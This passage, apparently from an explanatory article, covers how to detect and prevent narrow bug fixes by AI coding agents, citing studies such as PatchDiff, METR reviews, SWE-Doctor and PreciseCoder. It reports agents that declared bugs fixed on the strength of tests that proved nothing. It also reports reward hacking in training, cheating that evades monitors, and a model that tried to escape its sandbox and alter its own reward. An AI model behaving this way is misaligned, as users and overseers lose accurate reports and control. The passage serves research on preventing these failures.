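| Random names plus all listed names, called directly | Exposed | Exposed | Missed | Exposed |
| The same call in three forms | Missed | Missed | Exposed | Missed |
| Query for the old default | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
| Scan for the text `load_profile` | Exposed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

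The random names and the three forms together expose all four, which no single check does. Running the random names through all three forms would combine the two checks into one test.

### Comparing the patch with another version

If a correct fix already exists, a tester can run it and the patch on the same inputs and look for differences.

Users rarely have a reference fix, but they can compare a patch with the old code. On the original ten calls, patch A changes one answer, B changes two, C five and D eight. These counts don't show which patch is right, but a user who wanted every unknown call flagged would see from the list of changed answers that patch A had changed only `load_profile`.

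Researchers who study benchmarks can compare a patch with a reference fix. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. When a patch and the official fix gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak. They found 36 tasks with weak tests across two subsets, Lite and Verified. Of the patches for those tasks that had passed the original tests, 170 of 599 in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%) failed the new ones.

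These rates apply only to tasks with known weaknesses, which make up 7.7% of Lite and 5.2% of Verified, so they don't measure how often passing patches are wrong in general. The study's headline count of 345 wrong patches includes some that the researchers found when they repaired the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the official fix changed, so they first ran each project's full test suite, which rejected 68 patches (7.8%).

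The researchers then used PatchDiff, a tool they had built. It traces how existing tests reach the changed code, then gives a language model that part of the code along with the patch being checked and the official fix. The model tries to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each such test 20 times with each patch to discard unreliable tests. It found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the official fix.

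Many of those patches may still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of them and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not tell whether the other 51 were correct. Two of the four correct ones differed from the official fix only because that fix contained irrelevant changes.

Six of the 22 wrong patches were partial fixes, the category closest to narrow fixes. One was for a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that crashed when a setting was a fraction between 0 and 1. The agent corrected some of the faulty code, but certain fractions still caused an error. If the sample is representative, about 20 of the 877 passing patches, or 2%, were partial fixes. The true share could be much higher, because two thirds of the sample remained undecided and PatchDiff can't find every difference.

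Another eleven wrong patches broke something that had worked before. For example, SymPy, an algebra library, had a bug that made it reject ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. One agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed this by creating such a point.

In Wang and colleagues' study, extra changes caused the difference in 21 of the 77 patches, and missing changes in only four. Jin and colleagues found that missing changes were more common than extra ones when they traced failures to agents' earlier patches. But Wang and colleagues looked only at patches that had passed the tests, and a patch that leaves out a necessary change is more likely to fail them and be excluded from the sample.

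A reference fix can also be a poor standard. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change. But if the reference fix is itself narrow, the standard is too lenient, because an equally narrow patch will match it.

### Working out what a passing test has checked

Gao studied several cases where an agent or a test relied on the wrong evidence that a bug was fixed. The Django test passed if a flush happened at any point, so Gao made a stricter version that cleared the record after a write and then called `flush()`. Devstral's patch passed this version, but Qwen3-Coder's failed.

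In a case from the testing tool pytest, the function that retrieves recorded warnings was supposed to match the requested category or any of its subcategories. Agents running both models changed the condition to require an exact match. The two tests they could see passed, and the agents declared the bug fixed. But a request for any kind of warning no longer returned a `UserWarning`. Some of the project's other tests failed as a result, so the agents could have found the error by running the full test suite.

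An agent's own tests can fail to provide any evidence that its patch works. In five cases that Gao examined, an agent wrote a test script with stand-ins for parts of the real program. Each script passed on both the agent's patch and the original faulty code. Two of the agents submitted their work after seeing the script succeed. A tester can catch this by running every new test on the old code first, because a test that already passes there can't show that the patch fixed anything.

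Models can also reach the right verdict but misdescribe the evidence for it. In a separate experiment, two models interpreted records of test runs. All 122 of their verdicts were correct, but 16 answers misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the checks supported. Gao used fairly small open models throughout and chose many of the cases for what they could reveal, so the results don't show how common these problems are.

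### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read the request and the patch and judge whether the patch is correct. GPT-5 did this well on EvilGenie's short contest programs, but newer models did badly on larger projects in an experiment from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026).

Researchers turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. Ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through the chains. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent continued from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests graded every submission, and the agents never saw the results.

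For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each agent and paired each with a correct one by the same agent for the same request. All ten models reviewed the resulting 2,180 implementations and were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

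Suppose 20 of 100 patches are narrow, and a strict reviewer rejects 65% of the narrow ones and 50% of the others. These rates match the best separation between wrong and correct code in the study. The reviewer rejects 13 narrow patches and 40 good ones, so a rejected patch has about a 25% chance of being narrow, up from 20% before the review.

The results probably differ from EvilGenie's because GPT-5 had to recognise a kind of trick in a short program, whereas these reviewers had to find a mistake that the code's author had missed in a larger project. Asking a reviewer "Does this patch treat the reported case specially?" may therefore work better than asking whether the patch is correct, though neither study tested this.

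Agents submitted their work when their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking behavior that the request didn't involve. Another cause was leaving out part of the specification, which is closer to a narrow fix.

The paper's headline comparison overstates the effect of unchecked mistakes. Agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of chains of requests. A large drop was inevitable, because a 95% success rate on each of 20 independent requests would leave only 36% of chains without a failure. The better evidence comes from giving agents the same request on two versions of the code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from code containing an undetected mistake than when they started from the developers' code.

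Telling the agent only "verification failed" after each failed request and allowing one repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. For two models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. A detection method that produces a concrete failing case, such as `fetch_token`, should therefore be more useful to the agent than a reviewer's rejection.

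A small number of false alarms did little harm. When the researchers randomly rejected correct work from two models, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work correct. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points.

### Human review

The largest test of human reviewers here is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches written by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

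METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Most of this gap can't be attributed to narrow fixes. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was poorly written, and only the first reason would normally cover a narrow fix. They also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests rarely seemed too strict. In a small separate check of 27 issues, maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

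METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a smaller review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on two other projects. METR staff examined 15 patches and judged none ready to merge, though four had passed the hidden tests. One of those four still lacked core functionality, and none of the four included adequate tests, so a maintainer would have had little help finding cases the patches missed.

A human reviewer who knows why the user complained can spot patch A quickly, because it adds a name to a table when the user wanted a new default. Patch C is harder to catch when it is applied to only one branch. The diff shows one correct line but not the two branches that still have the old default. The reviewer has to search the code for them, as the agent should have done.

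## Preventing narrow fixes

Reviewers have less to search for if the agent never writes a narrow fix. To prevent one, users can change the request, teams can change the steps an agent follows, and model developers can change the training. Researchers have measured some of these remedies, developers recommend others without publishing figures, and some are only plausible.

### Writing the request

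Anthropic offers customers a sample instruction to discourage agents from writing code just to fit the tests. The model is told to write a solution that works for all valid inputs, and to report a faulty test or an infeasible task instead of working around it. The instruction includes the line "Tests are there to verify correctness, not to define the solution." Anthropic gives no figures on how well it works. The closest measurement is from ImpossibleBench, where a strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems, but wording mattered much less on bug reports.

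An instruction like this rules out a special case for `load_profile`, but it doesn't define the class the user has in mind. The LLVM agents had instructions to generalise and still wrote rules that were too narrow on 13 of 19 tasks. A user who knows the rule should therefore state it. Here is a weak version of the request about unknown calls:

> This unknown function call should be untrusted: `load_profile()`.

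A much stronger version would be:

> In the checker, treat every function that is in neither table as untrusted, even if its source code is in this repository. Nobody has reviewed those functions. Apply the rule however a program makes the call, including direct calls, method calls and calls through a variable. `load_profile`, `fetch_token` and `render` are examples, not a full list. Functions in the trusted table must still pass. Don't edit the payments team's copy or reorganise the tables. If an existing test contradicts the rule, leave it alone and tell me.

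| Added phrase | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "every function that is in neither table" | Patch A, which adds one name, and patch B, which goes by spelling |
| "even if its source code is in this repository" | The reading in which "unknown" means the checker can't see the function's code |
| "Nobody has reviewed those functions" | A rule based on some other shared property, such as reading stored data |
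| "however a program makes the call" | Patch C in only one branch |
| "examples and not a full list" | Three new table entries |
| "Functions in the trusted table must still pass" | Patch D |
| "Don't edit the payments team's copy or reorganise the tables" | Changes the user has no authority to make, and unrelated tidying |
| "If an existing test contradicts the rule" | An exception written to satisfy a faulty test |

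The first phrase has the most effect. Examples matter more when the user can't put the rule into words, and they should then differ in every way that is irrelevant to the rule. Anthropic also advises customers to put examples inside marked tags so that the model can tell them from instructions. This should help with a model that interprets prompts literally, since it might otherwise treat three function names as three separate jobs.

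Knowing the reason for a rule helps an agent handle cases the rule's writer didn't anticipate. Suppose the program contains the line `clean = escape`. The name `clean` is in neither table, so under the rule the agent should flag it, but somebody has already reviewed `escape`, the function it runs. An agent that knows the reason can point out the conflict. Anthropic recommends giving reasons, but its published advice includes no measurements of how much they help with bug fixes.

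Few users could write the whole request, because they would need to know about the three branches and the payments team's copy. A user who doesn't know about them can state the rule, say that trusted functions must still pass, and ask the agent to find every place that applies the old default.

It might plausibly also help to add a general instruction to the project's instruction file, telling the agent to treat a reported case as an example and to state the rule it inferred. However, Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code that Claude ignores parts of an instruction file that is too long, so it may ignore this instruction if the file contains many others.

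The same guide recommends starting a new session with a better prompt after two failed corrections. A user has reached that point if they reported `load_profile` and then `load_orders`, and the agent added a table entry each time. The new prompt should state the rule, since a third example could easily lead the agent to add a third entry.

### Finding the class before editing

Anthropic's guide also recommends separating exploration from editing. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files without changing them and writes a plan, which the user can edit before approving. A useful plan for the checker would restate the rule, list `flagged`, `is_safe` and `check` as the places that apply the old default, and explain how the agent searched for them. A user who knows that programs can call functions as methods would quickly notice if the list had only one entry.

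Anthropic suggests skipping the plan when the user could describe the change in one sentence. That is reasonable for a typo but risky for this bug, because one sentence can describe patch A, or patch C in one branch. A better reason to skip the plan is knowing that the program makes the decision in only one place.

For large migrations, Anthropic recommends having the agent save a list of the files that need changing, then running a separate session on each one, starting with two or three to refine the prompt. A similar list for a bug fix would let the user count how many of the listed sites the agent had changed. It wouldn't help an agent that doesn't know what to write at each site, as the kernel experiments showed.

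Claude Code can also run a script whenever the agent tries to finish and block the agent from stopping until the script passes, although the agent may stop after eight consecutive blocks. If the script tests only `load_profile()`, patch A will always pass.

### Writing tests from the rule

A test that an agent writes from a bug report may cover only the symptom in the report. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of working towards such tests by running mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source agent, with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 74 bugs when it wrote its own tests, and 71, 71 and 73 when three specialised test generators supplied them.

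Even valid tests, which failed on the original code and passed on the official fix, hardly helped. On the bugs where each of the three generators produced a valid test, the number of bugs the agent fixed changed by −1, 0 and +2, respectively.

In one case, Django's admin pages displayed Chinese text in JSON fields as escape codes. The bug affected both the editable form and a read-only page, but the generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, leaving the escape codes on the read-only page.

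Guo and colleagues built an agent, also called SWE-Doctor, to prevent this. It lists the behaviors required by the bug report and writes a separate test for each. It then runs the failing tests under a debugger to trace the cause, and gives the results to mini-SWE-agent. The agent must review the list before submitting. The table gives averages over five models on 436 Python bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 107 from SWE-Bench Pro.

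| Agent | Resolved, Verified | Resolved, Pro | Cost per bug, Verified | Cost per bug, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Doctor | 75.7% | 59.4% | $0.43 | $0.64 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 73.7% | 50.5% | $0.23 | $0.52 |
| live-SWE-agent | 71.8% | 51.4% | $0.22 | $0.40 |

It is not clear that these gains come from broader tests. On a sample of 50 bugs, replacing the separate tests with ones from the older generators lowered the success rate from 56% to between 46% and 48%, a difference of four or five bugs. On bugs where the generated tests were valid, using the separate tests without the debugger raised the success rate from 53.3% to 60.0%. Those percentages are consistent with a group of 15 bugs, which would mean the agent resolved nine instead of eight. On SWE-Bench Pro, the full system helped slightly more when its tests were invalid than when they were valid, so much of its benefit probably comes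 from the debugger.

SWE-Doctor builds its list only from behavior stated in the report, which keeps the model from inventing requirements. If the user complains only about `load_profile`, the list has one item and patch A satisfies it. If the user states the rule, the same process could produce tests for functions the user never named.

#### Agreeing on which inputs are wrong

Amazon's coding tool Kiro has the user approve a definition of the buggy inputs before it writes any code. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* calls this definition the bug condition, *C*. A second definition, *P*, describes correct behavior for those inputs. If *F* is the old code and *F′* is the patched code, the patch must satisfy two properties:

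Fix: if *C*(*x*) holds, then *F′*(*x*) satisfies *P*

Preservation: if *C*(*x*) does not hold, then *F′*(*x*) = *F*(*x*)

Kiro's worked example is a function that deletes a value from a binary search tree, a structure that keeps values in order. The function crashes when the deleted node has two children and the right child has no left child. *C* describes exactly those deletions. *P* requires the function to remove the node without crashing and keep the remaining values in order.

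Kiro shows the user *C*, *P* and a suspected cause. It then writes property-based tests for both properties and runs them on the old code. The fix tests should fail, which confirms the suspected cause, and the preservation tests should pass because they record what the old code already does. Kiro changes the code only after this run, in this case one line, and then runs both sets again.

For the checker, *C* would be "the name is in neither table" and *P* would be "the checker flags the call". Patches A and B fail the fix property, and patch D fails preservation because it changes the answer for `escape`.

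The method can backfire if *C* is too narrow. Suppose Kiro reads the complaint literally and proposes "the name is `load_profile`" as the bug condition. Patch A then passes both sets of tests. Patch C fails because it changes the answers for `fetch_token` and the other three unknown calls, which the preservation property now requires to stay the same. If the user approves that condition without much thought, the general fix can't pass the tests until somebody revises the condition.

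Kiro says the approval step exists so users can correct a condition that is too narrow or too broad. It also says that performance problems and race conditions, where the result depends on timing, are harder to express this way. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives the tree example and one real memory leak but no success rates, so it belongs with the recommended remedies.

#### Putting the rule in one place

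The three branches of the checker could share one function:

```python
def is_untrusted(name):
    return name not in TRUSTED
```

If `flagged`, `is_safe` and `check` all call the same function, the next change to the default needs only one edit. A fourth branch will follow the same rule if its author uses that function.

The agent still has to find all three copies to create the shared function, so the benefit comes later. The first change is also larger. `check` currently receives the table as an argument, so the code that calls it may have to change too, and a user who asked for a small fix may object. Any later mistake in the shared function would affect every branch. Programmers have long had good reasons to avoid duplicate rules, but removing them is only a plausible remedy for narrow fixes by agents.

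### Changing what training rewards

Model developers can reduce the reward for patch A by testing cases the model can't predict. In the earlier invented example, one round of training with a fixed test of `load_profile` raised patch A's share of attempts from 30% to about 40%, with patch C making up the rest. If the scoring program instead picks one of the five unknown calls at random for each attempt, patch A passes a fifth as often, or 19% of the time, while patch C still passes 60% of the time. After one round, A's share falls from 30% to 0.057 / (0.057 + 0.42), or about 12%.

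Hidden tests become less reliable with reuse. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of a program on the same ten hidden cases, and each version handles 70% of the intended class. If their failures are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one version passes all ten. A developer who keeps that version will think it handles the whole class. Training reuses tests far more heavily, so the final evaluation needs cases that played no part in training.

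#### PreciseCoder and complete repairs

Zhan and colleagues built PreciseCoder, an October 2026 training method, to curb unnecessary edits, and it also rewards complete repairs. Two thirds of the reward's weight is on whether the program passes its tests, and one third is on F₁, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of faults that the model repaired, and precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed. To check whether a fault was repaired, the scoring program puts the model's edit for that fault into an otherwise correct program and runs the tests.

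The table shows results for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Training reward | Programs passing | Recall | Precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.5% | 48.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 |
| Tests only | 55.1% | 60.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| Tests and recall | 57.2% | 74.1% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| Tests and F₁ (PreciseCoder) | 55.3% | 72.9% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

PreciseCoder achieved much higher recall than tests alone, but the extra repaired faults barely changed the pass rate in this experiment. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model resolved 32.7% of issues with PreciseCoder and 28.1% with tests alone. For the 27B model, the figures were 70.8% and 69.5%.

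The method still depends on good tests, because Zhan and colleagues set recall to its maximum whenever a program passes. Suppose each branch of the checker needs one changed line and the reference repair changes all three. Before the training algorithm rescales the scores, the published formulas would give these rewards:

| Tests used for the reward | Patch C in one branch | Patch C in all three |
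|---|---|---|
| All three forms of call | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Direct calls only | 1.00 | 0.83 |

If the tests cover only direct calls, they pass with or without the edits in the other two branches. The formula therefore counts those edits as unnecessary and scores the narrow fix higher than the general one. Zhan and colleagues trained on programs whose tests caught the inserted bugs, so their results don't show how often this would happen with weaker tests.

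#### Penalties and repaired tasks

A developer could also have a monitor read each attempt and lower the reward for special-casing. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of attempts that write `load_profile` into the checker, but only 20% of those that hide the name in a configuration file. If caught attempts earn nothing, the hidden version earns a reward eight times as often as the obvious one.

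Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, GRAFT could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, but they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

Repairing the training tasks removes the opportunity to cheat. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and rolled back three days of training. In April, the company froze changes to its production training tasks for about a month while it reviewed them. More than 10% had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings.

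Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where it had found reward hacking or judged it possible. In simulations, that model tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal systems and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did this to a comparable degree. The result is a strong reason to repair faulty tasks, but the experiment didn't measure whether repairing them leads agents to fix bugs more broadly. Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

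### Allowing the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the faulty task but changes the instruction. During training, the developer adds text to the prompt that allows the shortcut or even requests it, then leaves that text out when people use the model. The hope is that the model learns to cheat only when the prompt allows it, rather than as a general habit.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to narrow fixes. They trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, on answers to Python problems that hard-coded the result of one visible test. They counted a new answer as reward hacking if it passed the visible test but failed either of two hidden ones. When the training prompts included an instruction to hard-code, the model later hacked less and gave more correct answers than when it was trained without one. With two of the four instructions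 they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training example was a hack.

Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the effect doesn't come just from changing the prompt between training and use. The exact wording can also matter a lot. In a separate experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

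Wichers and colleagues trained their models to imitate a fixed set of answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the idea with reinforcement learning on two small models, using arithmetic puzzles in which a model could tamper with the test. Both models cheated on nearly every puzzle during training, when the prompt included the extra text, but almost never after the text was removed. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a related method, which generates answers under an instruction that discourages the shortcut, then trains the model on those answers under an instruction that encourages it.

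Anthropic's best-known result on inoculation prompting concerns a different benefit. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the company's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, in which models that learned to exploit faulty coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Of the remedies tested, inoculation prompting most reliably prevented the exploits from leading to this wider misbehaviour.

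Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, using a training environment based on ImpossibleBench's contest problems. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. These models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misaligned behavior when trained without inoculation, but close to models that had never learned to cheat when trained with it. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the set-up.

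They also tried to convey the same message in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model's answers to questions about reward hacking endorsed this view, but after the same reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models with no inoculation.

An ordinary request to fix the checker may resemble an inoculation prompt used in training. In one such prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, and a developer in a hurry might write much the same thing. A model that has learned to hard-code under that instruction could then return patch A. Model developers should test for this with the kinds of requests users write before relying on inoculation.

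### Pushing too hard for a general fix

Any of these remedies can produce patch D if it rewards only breadth, so the hidden tests used in training need to include trusted functions as well as unknown ones.

Prompts involve the same trade-off. Suppose that adding "fix every similar problem" to a request lowers the share of narrow patches from 60% to 15% but raises the share of over-broad ones from 2% to 15%. The instruction would prevent 45 narrow patches per hundred requests and cause 13 over-broad ones. It is worth adding unless an over-broad patch does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a narrow one, which it easily could in a cleanup script that deletes accounts.

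Anthropic warns that a reviewing agent told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that acting on all of them leads to needless abstractions and tests for impossible cases. It suggests asking the reviewer to report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. It also recommends asking most Claude models to check their work before finishing, but says the same request can make Opus 5 check too much.

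Penalising extra edits can also lower the pass rate. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded the small model only for passing tests and for precision, it edited just 2.6 lines on average, but its pass rate was 52.3%, three points lower than with PreciseCoder. Adding already-correct programs to the training tasks also made the model's repairs more precise. A model learns from these tasks that some programs need no change, which it can't learn directly from broken programs alone.
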